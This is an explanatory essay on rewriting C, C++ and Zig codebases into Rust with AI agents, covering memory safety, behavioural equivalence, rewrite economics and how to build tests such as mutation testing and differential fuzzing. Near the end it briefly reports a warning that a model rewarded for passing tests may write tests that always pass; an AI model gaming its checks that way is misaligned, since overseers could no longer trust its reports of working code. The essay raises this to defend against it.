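# Rewriting large codebases in another language with AI models, and checking the result

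## Memory safety, translation and what has to be checked

Rewriting software in another programming language means writing a new program that does what the old one did. Companies have done this for decades. Twitter moved from Ruby to Scala for speed and reliability, Dropbox moved backend services from Python to Go, and banks have moved old Cobol systems to Java (Hong and Ryu, *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, 2025). Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand. Large language models can now write most of the new code, producing hundreds of thousands of lines in days.

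Many of these rewrites translate C, C++ or Zig into Rust. C, C++ and Zig are used for operating systems, browsers and other software that has to run fast and manage memory directly, but they do not guarantee memory safety. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it should not, such as memory it has already released or space past the end of an array. Most languages ensure this with a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory while the program runs. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) explains that low-level systems software often cannot accept the overhead of a garbage collector. Rust does not need one because its compiler checks most of the rules for memory safety before the program runs.

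### A buffer overflow in C and in Rust

This C function stores a number in an array:

```c
void set_score(int *scores, int i, int value) {
    scores[i] = value;
}
```

Suppose a C function receives the address of an array, a position and a value, and writes the value at that position. The address doesn't include the array's length. If the array holds three numbers, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the caller passes position 3, the compiled code will typically write just past the end of the array, which is a buffer overflow. This overwrites whatever was there, perhaps another variable, and the program may run for hours before anything visible goes wrong. An attacker who controls the position and the value can choose what to overwrite.

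The Rust version looks much the same:

```rust
fn set_score(scores: &mut [i32], i: usize, value: i32) {
    scores[i] = value;
}
```

The type `&mut [i32]` is a slice, which holds an address and a length. Before writing, the program compares the position with the length (a bounds check). If the position is too large, the program panics, which means it stops with an error without writing. The Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* gives this message for position 99 in a three-element array: "index out of bounds: the len is 3 but the index is 99". The caller's mistake remains, but it now causes a crash at a known line instead of silent corruption somewhere else.

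Even this translation changes which positions a caller can pass. A C caller can pass −1, but Rust's `usize` type has no negative numbers. Every caller that computes a position as a signed integer therefore needs a conversion, and someone has to decide how to handle −1.

Real overflows are harder to spot than this one. Microsoft describes a vulnerability in its Edge browser where the code correctly checked an offset into a string, but a later call changed the string's size, and the copy after that wrote out of bounds. Moving the check closer to the copy fixed the bug, but Microsoft complained that any routine cleanup of the code could reintroduce it.

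### The 70% figure

People who argue for Rust often cite the figure that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, which comes mainly from two companies' own records. Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors cause roughly 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes and enters in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and that the share had barely changed in over a decade of code review, training and automated analysis. A companion post, Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), credits the finding to Matt Miller's 2019 talk at the BlueHat IL security conference. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports about the same share among 912 high or critical severity bugs found since 2015 in the Chromium project, which develops the code underneath Google's Chrome browser. Half of those memory errors were use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using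 memory it has given back.

Both numbers are shares of vulnerabilities, a small subset of bugs, in codebases written largely in C and C++, so they don't describe software in general. Chromium also counted only serious vulnerabilities. The share has changed where the mix of languages has. SecurityWeek's *Google Sees Drop in Memory Safety Bugs in Android as Code Matures* reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) puts them below 20% in 2025. By then, Google had moved much of its new Android development to memory-safe languages. Chrome remains mostly C++. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), its security team expects the extra runtime defences it is adding to that C++ to bring diminishing returns within a few years, and names languages like Rust as the long-term solution.

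### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe blocks

Bounds checks don't prevent use-after-free. Rust relies on ownership for that, and Rust's *What Is Ownership?* summarizes it in a few rules. Each value has only one variable as its owner at a time. When the block of code containing the owner ends, the owner goes out of scope and the program frees the value. If a programmer assigns a string from `s1` to `s2`, ownership moves to `s2`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `s1`. Otherwise, the program would free the same memory twice when both variables went out of scope, which can corrupt memory.

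Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without becoming its owner. According to Rust's *Borrowing*, the compiler's borrow checker guarantees that no value is destroyed while references to it exist. The checker also rejects code that changes a value through one reference while another reference to it is still in use. This rule seems needlessly strict in a toy program like the one in Klabnik's *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust*, where the value is the number 5.

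A second Edge vulnerability shows what the rule is for. The browser took a pointer to a JavaScript object's buffer, then converted another value to an integer. That conversion could run JavaScript that freed the buffer before the browser used the pointer. Microsoft traced the bug to having several pointers to data that can change, and wrote that C and C++ lack the tools to prevent such errors. Safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rejects code that could break memory safety, prevents them.

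The compiler's analysis is conservative, so it rejects some valid programs because it cannot prove they are valid. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* gives this as the reason unsafe blocks exist. An unsafe block marks code where the compiler allows operations it cannot check, and the programmer is responsible for them. These operations include following a raw pointer (a bare address, as in C), calling a C library function and changing a global variable. The borrow checker still checks ordinary references inside the block.

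A mistake in an unsafe block can do damage well outside it. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* therefore defines unsafe code as sound only if no safe code that uses it can cause undefined behavior. Vander Stoep estimates that about 4% of Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep also describes a buffer overflow in the unsafe Rust code of CrabbyAVIF, an image library, which Google caught before public release.

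Memory safety also does not guarantee correctness, and safe Rust can still compute the wrong answer. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* lists deadlocks, memory leaks and arithmetic overflow among the faults that the compiler does not treat as violations.

### Translating, and keeping the behaviour

Code translated into Rust is not necessarily safe Rust. Hong and Ryu give an example using C2Rust, a transpiler, which is a program that translates code by rules rather than with a language model. They start with a small C function that divides a numerator by a denominator. It takes pointers to the fraction and to the place where the answer will be stored. It returns −1 if the denominator is zero; otherwise it stores the quotient and returns 0. C2Rust's output behaves the same way but keeps both raw pointers, so it has to declare the whole function unsafe. If a programmer later frees the fraction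 too early, the compiler will not report an error.

Hong and Ryu's improved version takes a reference, which cannot be used to free memory, and returns an `Option`, a value that is either `Some(quotient)` or `None`. To write it, the translator has to know which pointers own their data, which only refer to it, and which parameter is really an output, all of which C leaves implicit. TRACTOR, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to automate this second kind of translation at the quality of a skilled Rust developer, with language models among its methods.

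Models can supply the missing information by inference from the surrounding code, and they can infer wrongly. What the translation has to achieve is behavioural equivalence: the source program (the old one) and the new program give the same observable results for every permitted input. With *S* for the source program, *T* for the translation and *P* for the set of permitted inputs, the condition is

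*T*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) for every *x* in *P*.

What counts as observable differs between projects. For a command-line tool, it normally includes the output, the exit code and any files the tool writes. It may also include the exact wording of error messages, if other people's scripts search for it. For the fraction function, −1 in C has to count as the same result as `None` in Rust.

Compiling does not show that a translation meets any part of this condition, because the compiler examines only *T*. A version that divided the denominator by the numerator would still compile. Tests compare results, but only on inputs that somebody chose or generated. The fraction function takes two 32-bit integers, so it has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

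Tests can miss ordinary errors. Hong and Ryu describe their function as one that rounds down, but C's integer division drops the fractional part, so −42 divided by 5 gives −8. A translator who took "rounds down" literally and used Rust's `div_euclid`, which does round down when the divisor is positive, would get −9. Both versions give 8 for 42 divided by 5, so a test suite with only positive fractions would not catch the error.

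An early experiment by Yang and colleagues, which Hong and Ryu summarise, shows how much results can differ between these standards. The team used Claude 2, a model now several generations old, to translate 520 functions from competitive programming solutions. The compiler's type checks accepted 339 of the translations. Property-based testing, which here ran each translation and a mechanically converted copy of the original on many generated inputs, passed 209. Model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible executions, passed 193 with a limit on how far it explored and 15 without one. Translations that failed the unlimited version were not necessarily wrong, since a model checker can also run out of time on a correct program. Current models would do far better at every stage, but the stages still test different things.

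### Undefined behaviour

For some inputs, the old program has no correct result to preserve. If the fraction function divides −2,147,483,648 by −1, the quotient is one more than the largest number a 32-bit signed integer can hold. In C this is undefined behaviour, which means the compiled program may do anything. On a typical Intel machine it crashes, while on many ARM machines it continues with the original negative number. Rust specifies that this division panics.

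C compilers may also assume that undefined behaviour never happens and delete code that would matter only if it did, so the same source file can behave differently at different optimisation settings. The Rust documentation warns that undefined behaviour in a C function can affect the Rust code that calls it, and vice versa. This is a risk for anyone who replaces a program piece by piece, because the two languages run together until the translation is finished.

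Inputs that trigger undefined behaviour fall outside *P*, so behavioural equivalence places no requirement on them, and somebody has to choose what the new program does. In a C program that has made the `set_score` call with position 3 for years, the stray write may have landed harmlessly in unused space. The direct Rust translation panics, and a customer's nightly job stops. The translator could keep the panic, return an error, ignore the write, or make the array one element longer, which may be what the original programmer intended. Running the old program won't settle the choice, because its result depended on the particular compiler and memory layout.

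In C, the result is undefined when adding two signed integers causes an overflow. In Rust, a debug build panics, while an optimised build may wrap round to a negative number, so a translation can behave one way in testing and another after release.

### Writing the code and checking it

The old advice was never to attempt a full rewrite. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, gave the best-known statement of it in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), on his site Joel on Software. His example was the browser company Netscape, which rewrote its code from scratch and went almost three years without a major release while its market share collapsed. Spolsky argued that a rewrite loses knowledge as well as time. Old code looks ugly, he said, because it is full of bug fixes, such as one for machines that run low on memory and another for the user who pulls out a floppy disk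 while the program is reading it. Each bug took weeks of real use to discover, and a rewrite discards all the fixes. He thought programmers underrate this loss because "It's harder to read code than to write it."

The argument that rewrites lose too much time has weakened a great deal. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, editing files, compiling them, running tests and trying again. Willison (2026) relays that the author of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, used agents to move it from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices and added over a million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to review a million lines, which is more than a year of full-time work.

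The verification burden is the work of establishing that code is correct, as distinct from the work of writing it. Models have reduced this burden because they can write tests, review changes and construct proofs, but they have reduced the work of writing code more. An agent finds out within seconds if its code does not compile, and soon enough if a test fails, but it gets no such signal when a test is missing.

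A rewrite has some advantages over new software. The Rust compiler checks memory safety everywhere outside the unsafe blocks. Testers usually also have a ready-made oracle, which is a means of determining whether an output is right. It can be a test suite, a specification or, in a rewrite, the old program itself, since anyone can run both programs on the same input and compare the results. The old program is a flawed oracle because it has bugs of its own and gives arbitrary results where its behaviour is undefined. The comparison also covers only the conditions that someone sets up. For example, it will show whether Spolsky's floppy-disk fix survived the translation only if the tester thinks to remove the disk.

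## Deciding whether to rewrite, and which code

Agents have made rewrites affordable for many teams that could once rule them out on cost alone. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a move to 800,000 lines of Rust that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses a cheaper rewrite, in which agents translated the 185,000 lines of C in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, for a reported $8,600, or about 5 cents a line. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, sees no point in it and doesn't believe in rewrites into any language.

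Other people want to rewrite far more than this.

### The Great Refactor

The most detailed plan is *The Great Refactor* (2025), which Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. They start from the 70% figure for memory errors in C and C++ code. They argue that translating code into a memory-safe language removes this whole class of errors, instead of one error at a time as patching does. AI has made translation cheap, but the libraries that most need it often have no funding. Dnsmasq, which handles network names and addresses in many home routers, had one primary maintainer when several of its buffer overflows became public in 2017. Every company that relies on a library like this would gain from a rewrite, but none has enough reason to pay for it alone.

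Bradley and Sastry therefore propose a focused research organisation, a non-profit with a limited lifetime and one technical goal. It would translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, starting with parsers, network protocols and system utilities. It would pick libraries that much software depends on, that have few maintainers, and that have enough tests to check a translation. A library maintained by one overworked volunteer may well lack those tests, so the criteria could exclude some of the code that Bradley and Sastry most want to protect. The organisation would also help maintainers and Linux distributions adopt the new versions.

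The budget is $98.15 million over five years, or 98 cents a line. Of this, $69.9 million pays for 43 staff and $5 million pays for AI services. The AI services come to 5 cents a line, close to what the curl translation later cost. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) gives the size of Bun's old code as 535,000 lines, so the $165,000 Bun rewrite cost 31 cents a line. If AI services cost that much here, the whole project would cost about $124 million. Staffing is a tighter limit than money, because the budget has only 15 Rust engineers to validate translations, and each would have to check 1.3 million lines a year.

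Some of the proposal's figures are inconsistent. The US government's share is $100 million in the summary but $50–75 million in the detailed recommendations, where companies are expected to supply 30–40% of the total. Five years of work starting in August 2025, when the proposal came out, would also overrun the 2030 deadline.

Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that a fix costs $3,000, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. They do not state how many flaws they expect to find in 100 million lines, but the other numbers imply it. Removing one memory flaw saves, on average,

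0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000.

Saving $2 billion would then require about 74,000 memory flaws, or 740 per million lines. That is plausible, since Vander Stoep says Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines.

The exploited share is much less certain, and almost nine-tenths of the savings depend on it. If attackers exploit 0.05% of flaws instead of 0.5%, the savings drop to about $400 million. The 70% figure is also doubtful for well-maintained code. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's developers confirmed in 2026, Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14, or 17%. Using 17% instead of 70% cuts the savings to about $500 million. Both changes together cut them to $99 million, roughly the project's budget.

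The estimate may also be too low. Attackers seem to favour memory flaws. *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025) reports a Google analysis in which they made up 75% of the catalogued flaws used in zero-day exploits, which are attacks that begin before a fix exists. A single flaw in a popular library can also cost far more than $4.8 million. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, cost at least $500 million.

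Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, suggested in *Memory Safety at Scale* (2026) that AI could bring the end of the transition from C and C++ forward from 2060 to 2035, with a question mark after both dates. He still expects parts of operating system kernels and some open-source libraries to stay in C or C++ after "the big rewrite". Engines that generate machine code while they run, as browsers do for JavaScript, can have memory flaws whatever language their developers use.

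### One engineer, one month, one million lines

On 20 December 2025 Galen Hunt, a distinguished engineer at Microsoft, wrote in an advertisement for a job on his team that his goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030", using AI agents guided by algorithms that map the source code. He hoped to reach a pace of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code".

The Stack reports that the post spread widely and raised questions about Windows. Four days after posting, Hunt wrote in a clarification that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI. He said his team was researching how to move code from one language to another, and that he had not meant to imply that Rust was the endpoint.

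Bun's translation shows that agents can already produce code at about that pace, but an engineer working 160 hours in the month would have just over half a second to read each line.

In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, software engineering professor Arie van Deursen of Delft University of Technology admired the ambition but called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines of code in months. He was less worried about Microsoft, which probably has good automated tests, than about board members in government and finance, whose old systems run taxes, payments and social security. They would love to hear that they can put off the problem until the technology arrives, and he expects vendors to tell them so.

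His advice to them is to start on work that involves no translation:

- Separate the system into components that someone can replace one at a time.
- Learn what the system is meant to do, so that people can interpret any difference between old and new.
- Make the code more uniform.
- Build tests, using the old system's behaviour to generate them.
- Arrange to run old and new versions of a component side by side and compare the results.

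AI can help with some of this, van Deursen grants, but every step takes money and effort.

The successful translations of 2026 support his point about testing. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) reports that Andreas Kling started translating Ladybird, a new web browser, with parts of its JavaScript engine because they were fairly self-contained and well covered by test262, a large suite of JavaScript tests. Stenberg likewise attributes the agents' success with curl to its documentation, its thousands of test cases and the years of curl code in the models' training data. A government's benefits system may have none of these. Van Deursen's preparations would still be useful if the government later decided to keep the old code.

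### Writing only new code in Rust

A team can also keep memory flaws out of new code without rewriting its old code. People find and fix flaws as code ages, so Rebert describes vulnerabilities as having a half-life. If new code adds almost no memory flaws, the total falls as people fix the old ones.

Android is the best evidence that memory safety vulnerabilities can fall without a mass rewrite. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 of them in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. The newer figures in Vander Stoep also suggest that developers work faster in Rust than in C++. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Google's developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

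Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, against about 1,000 for C and C++. The 0.2 comes from a single flaw in 5 million lines, the CrabbyAVIF overflow, and Google may have missed others. But even if it missed 99, Rust's density would still be a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure. The estimate doesn't measure how translated code would do, because Android's developers wrote most of this Rust from scratch.

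The half-life argument is weaker in 2026 than it was before, because it depends on how quickly people used to find old flaws, and models now search old code much faster. According to Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, Android fixed nearly as many vulnerabilities in one month as it had memory vulnerabilities in all of 2019. The 2026 count covers flaws of every kind, so it doesn't show that memory errors are rising again, but it does make it risky to assume that a flaw nobody has found in ten years will stay hidden for another ten.

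Google now replaces some existing code instead of relying on new code alone. Pospelova (2026) says her team at Google replaced its common parsing and decoding libraries, such as those for images and audio, with Rust alternatives. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* covers an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version kept the original's speed, but that the translation still needed human oversight. These libraries are small compared with Android, and they read files that anyone on the internet can craft.

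Before a team pays for a translation, it should check whether a suitable rewrite already exists. Prossimo's *Compatibility with C is Key for Memory Safe Software* describes zlib-rs, a Rust version of the compression library zlib that C programs can use without changing their code, and Rustls, an encryption library with a layer that imitates OpenSSL.

### Hardening and sandboxing old code

Hardening adds protection to a program without changing its language. Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* quotes a 2024 Google post about a hardened version of the standard C++ library, which adds bounds checks to common data structures. A company like Google, with hundreds of millions of lines of C++, can get these checks by recompiling its existing code.

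Hardening the memory allocator, the part of a system that assigns memory to programs, can also keep flaws from being exploited. Android's allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, and a program crashes if it touches one. Vander Stoep reports that this made the flaw in CrabbyAVIF, which is written in Rust, impossible to exploit.

Bounds checks miss use-after-free bugs, which Rebert lists as a remaining gap. The Fil-C compiler can make existing C code safe against both these bugs and overflows, but he quotes estimates that programs then need up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. That may be acceptable for a small tool on a server but would be hard to justify for a phone or a browser.

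Sandboxing limits what an attacker can do after taking over a library. The program runs the library in a separate process that cannot, for example, open files or use the network. Chromium's developers follow a "Rule of 2", under which code should not combine all three of untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. Developers can meet this rule by sandboxing the code to reduce its privileges or by rewriting it in Rust. A sandbox limits the damage from logic errors as well as memory errors, but the program has to copy data between processes, and some libraries share too much memory with the rest of the program to separate easily.

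A team can also rewrite only the part that attackers can reach. Runtime Verification took one parser from the Linux kernel that had contained a known memory flaw and rewrote it in safe Rust behind the same C interface.

### Finding and fixing flaws in place

The strongest argument for repairing the old code instead of rewriting it is that repair works on every kind of flaw. Using Rust would not have prevented 67 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities. A small fix is also easier to review than a new program, and it leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

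Models have become good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Fixes have not kept up with the number of flaws found with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger for open-source code listed 37,966 findings, with 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes.

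The gap is smaller than those numbers suggest. Most of the findings were candidates that nobody had checked. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000, and it named human validation as the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (12%) confirmed as patched. The 18,000 issues in the headline were in Anthropic's own systems.

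Finding and fixing vulnerabilities in existing code works much better for an organisation that owns the code and pays people to maintain it. Volunteers may not have time even to read the reports, some of which are wrong. Curl's developers decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. The Great Refactor targets neglected libraries, where this approach works less well, but it would need maintainers too. A maintainer who can't find time for a ten-line fix is unlikely to take over 50,000 lines of Rust, so Bradley and Sastry would have to supply others. Their budget includes $2 million a year in grants for this.

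### Other reasons to change language

Security is often only part of the decision. Willison (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Jarred Sumner, Bun's author, was tired of worrying about crashes and disliked how long his list of bug fixes was. Ladybird's developers had hoped to use Swift, but gave up waiting for it to work well outside Apple's systems.

Speed is another common reason to rewrite. Botmonster Tech credits Cloudflare's rebuilt proxy with performance gains of up to 25%. However, *Rewriting in Rust* (Maćkowski and Grzelak, 2026) notes that some programs got faster only because their developers started afresh, and that a redesign in the old language might have made them just as fast. The paper also warns about larger program files and missing support for some platforms, and usually recommends adding Rust gradually.

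A program that depends on tools in several languages may build much faster after a rewrite into one, but moving from C to Rust can slow builds because Rust's compiler is slower than most C compilers. The supply of developers is a good reason to leave Cobol, whose programmers are retiring, but a poor one to leave C++. Bradley and Sastry quote a recruiter's claim that there are a thousand times as many C++ programmers as Rust programmers.

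### A worked decision for 50,000 lines of C

Suppose a company's product includes a 50,000-line C library that decodes images, and no Rust replacement exists. The numbers below are assumptions, though some are based on the sources above.

- **Flaws:** the library starts with 50 memory flaws, at Android's historical density. Once developers stop changing the code, the number halves every three years, leaving an average of 12.5 after six years.
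- **Losses:** removing a flaw saves $27,000 if strangers can supply the images, and $3,000 if they can't.
- **Translation:** agents cost $15,000, at Bun's rate per line.
- **Checking:** an engineer costs $280,000 a year, using Bradley and Sastry's salary and overheads. Checking the translation takes three months with good tests. With poor tests it takes a year, because someone has to build them first.
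- **Sandbox:** an engineer can build one in two months for $47,000, and it stops 80% of exploits.

In the first row of the table, the code takes images from strangers, has good tests and has not changed for six years. Each of the other rows changes one of these conditions.

| Library | Loss avoided by rewriting | Cost of rewriting | Net gain from rewriting | Net gain from a sandbox | Better choice |
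|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, well tested, unchanged for six years | $338,000 | $85,000 | $253,000 | $193,000 | Rewrite |
| Poor tests | $338,000 | $295,000 | $43,000 | $193,000 | Sandbox |
| Changes every day, outside maintainers stay with C | $1,350,000 | $785,000 | $565,000 | $913,000 | Sandbox |
| Reads only images the company made | $38,000 | $85,000 | −$47,000 | −$47,000 | Leave it in C |

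Code that changes daily has more flaws for a rewrite to remove than code that nobody touches, but it is harder to translate because the translation goes out of date at once. Curl's developers merged more than 300 commits, including about 200 bug fixes, during the roughly three weeks that agents spent translating it. The table includes $700,000 for copying such changes into the Rust version, assuming this takes half of one engineer's time for five years. If the maintainers agreed to switch to Rust themselves, that cost would disappear and rewriting would easily be the better choice.

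Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result in the first row. If a model finds half the flaws and the company fixes them, the net gain from rewriting falls to $84,000. If the library already runs in a sandbox, the gain falls to about $13,000, which is too small to decide the matter because these estimates are rough. The product's users would otherwise bear most of the losses that a rewrite prevents, so a company that counts only its own costs may decide to do nothing.

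If the library shares too much memory with the rest of the product for a sandbox to be practical, and its tests are poor, the company could rewrite just the parser. In this example, the parser has 8,000 lines and half of the remaining flaws, and an engineer can build its tests and check the translation in three months. The work would cost about $72,000 and avoid $169,000 in losses, for a net gain of about $96,000. Rewriting the whole library would gain less than half of that.

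## Building the tests that compare the old program with the new one

A team that translates the code before writing tests cannot tell when the translation is finished, because agents will keep producing plausible code for as long as they run, and most of it will compile. For this reason, *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) requires a working oracle, a way to check whether the new program behaves correctly, before a migration starts.

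In *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026), Intel researchers Arvinte and Cornelius describe using a language model to translate the command-line program that comes with libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, from C to Rust. They deliberately ignored the existing test suite. The model turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust, which compiled without any unsafe blocks. The `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was a line that compared two memory addresses instead of their contents, so the result was always false. Several file-system functions were empty placeholders.

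Repairing this took eight hours of developers' time and only $6.50 in model use, on top of about $2,500 for the translation. The low repair cost is weak evidence for translating first, because by the end the developers had confirmed only that one benchmark script ran without a crash and that `git blame` gave identical output on one repository. Other commands could still contain errors, since a wrong answer is much harder to notice than a crash.

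Writing the tests before the translation exists also keeps them independent of it, because the only behaviour to copy is the old program's. Someone who writes tests afterwards has usually read the translation and can easily copy its behaviour into the expected results.

### Making the old tests run on both programs

An existing test suite often won't run on the new program, because many of its tests call functions inside the old one. Anthropic recommends having a model sort the tests into those that check only external behaviour and those that depend on the old program's internals.

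A C tool that resizes images might have two kinds of tests. One runs the tool on a file and compares the output with a stored copy, which works for any version of the tool. The other calls an internal function, `grow_buffer`, and checks that the buffer has doubled in size. A Rust version would probably use Rust's own growable arrays and have no such function, so the second test couldn't run on it.

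The model then rewrites the external tests so that they run on both programs. The simplest form of these tests is a list of cases, each with a command, input files and expected output, plus a script that runs them on either program. Bun already had a large test suite in TypeScript, which was neither its old language nor its new one.

Rewritten tests can become weaker without anyone noticing. Suppose the original test required exit code 2 and the message "file not found", but the new one only checks that the exit code isn't zero. The new test will pass on a translation that exits with code 1 and prints nothing. Anthropic uses separate agents to look for assertions that the rewriting has weakened.

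The tests tied to internals still contain useful knowledge. Somebody may have written the `grow_buffer` test after a customer's image turned out to be too large for the buffer. A portable replacement would resize an image of that size. If the team deletes the test without replacing it, it could lose the kind of bug fix that Spolsky worried about losing.

If the Rust version of a C library keeps the same C interface, the existing tests of that interface can run against it unchanged, and so can any program that uses the library. Stenberg notes that hundreds of open-source applications use curl's interface, and each is in effect another test.

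Anthropic's last step is to check the tests, which should pass on the original program and fail on deliberately broken code. If a test fails on the original, either its expected result is wrong or the original has a bug.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing systematically breaks the code to check the tests, which a developer can also do by hand in a few places. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. If any test fails, that mutant counts as killed. A mutant that survives points to behaviour that no test checks.

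This function returns a delivery charge. Orders of 50 or more are free, and the rest pay 5:

```c
int delivery(int total) {
    if (total >= 50) return 0;
    return 5;
}
```

Suppose the suite has two tests, an order of 80 that should cost 0 and an order of 20 that should cost 5.

| Change to the code | Result with two tests | Test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | Killed | Order of 80 or 20 |
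| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Killed | Order of 80 |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Killed | Order of 20 |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives | Order of 50, not yet in the suite |
| `50` becomes `49` | Survives | Order of 49, not yet in the suite |

The two tests run every line and take both branches, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But they kill only three of the five mutants, a mutation score of 60%. Adding tests with orders of 49 and 50 raises the mutation score to 100%.

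Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` makes no difference if `total` is always a whole number. Someone has to recognise these mutants and leave them out of the score, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

A team can do all this on the old program before translating anything. The most useful mutants imitate translators' mistakes, such as rounding a negative number the wrong way, treating a signed number as unsigned, or counting bytes of text instead of characters. Models can write such mutants. If building and testing one takes a minute, 10,000 mutants take about 167 hours of computing, or under two hours on 100 machines. A random sample of 400 would estimate the mutation score to within about five percentage points.

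Tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss translation errors, because mutants change only the program's own code. Some of the old program's behaviour comes from its language's standard library, such as how it orders accented names. A translation can get this wrong even though no line in the old program corresponds to the mistake.

### Krieger's port, and tests written by models

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, didn't have a test suite like Bun's when he moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. His team shipped the tool as a single file, which took about eight minutes to build for each platform, or half an hour per release. After the port, it took about two seconds.

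Krieger had Claude, Anthropic's model, write a small script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both programs and compared the outputs. He treated any change in behaviour as a bug. A separate agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Another check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

Claude then designed its own end-to-end tests, and for four nights in a row it ran them and fixed whatever broke. Anthropic reports that this caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have predicted. It doesn't say how many, so it is hard to judge whether a fifth night would have found more. The testing evidently took longer than the translation, since Anthropic describes the port as a weekend's work.

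If a model misreads the Python code when translating it, it could misread it the same way when writing the expected results for its own tests. Running the old program to get the expected results avoids this. The model then chooses only the inputs, although it may still overlook the same cases when choosing them as when translating.

Arvinte and Cornelius at Intel measured how much of a program such tests can reach. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 68 small C libraries and asked for tests that took every branch, using only public functions and avoiding undefined behaviour. The tests were in Rust but called the C code, so they could later run on a translation too. The tests covered 88% of branches on average, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. Two libraries had much lower coverage, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that public functions couldn't reach any more of their code.

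Translation guided by these tests gave results as good as translation guided by tests that experts wrote. That is encouraging for small libraries with no tests, though branch coverage alone can miss weak assertions, as the delivery example shows. Arvinte and Cornelius also warn that a model rewarded for passing tests may write tests that always pass. Mutation testing would expose these, because they would still pass after bugs were deliberately added to the code.

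### Differential fuzzing, step by step

A person or a model chose every input in the tests so far. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, often millions of them. In differential fuzzing, the fuzzer runs the old program and the new one on each input and reports any difference.

The program that connects the fuzzer to the two versions is called a harness. This one is for the fraction function that Hong and Ryu use as their example:

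```rust
fuzz_target!(|input: (i32, i32)| {
    let (num, den) = input;
    if num == i32::MIN && den == -1 {
        return; // undefined in C, so skip it
    }
    let old = old_divide(num, den); // runs the C function
    let new = divide(num, den);     // runs the Rust function
    assert_eq!(old, new);
});
```

The fuzzer supplies two integers. The harness skips the one pair whose result is undefined in C, runs both functions and stops if the results differ. `old_divide` converts C's error code of −1 to Rust's `None`. This harness would expose the `div_euclid` rounding mistake within a few runs, because half of random numerators are negative.

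Test inputs are harder to generate when they must follow a format. A GIF file has to begin with "GIF87a" or "GIF89a", and six random bytes will match one of these about seven times in a quadrillion. Given purely random bytes, both programs would reject almost every input, so they would agree even if they handled valid files differently.

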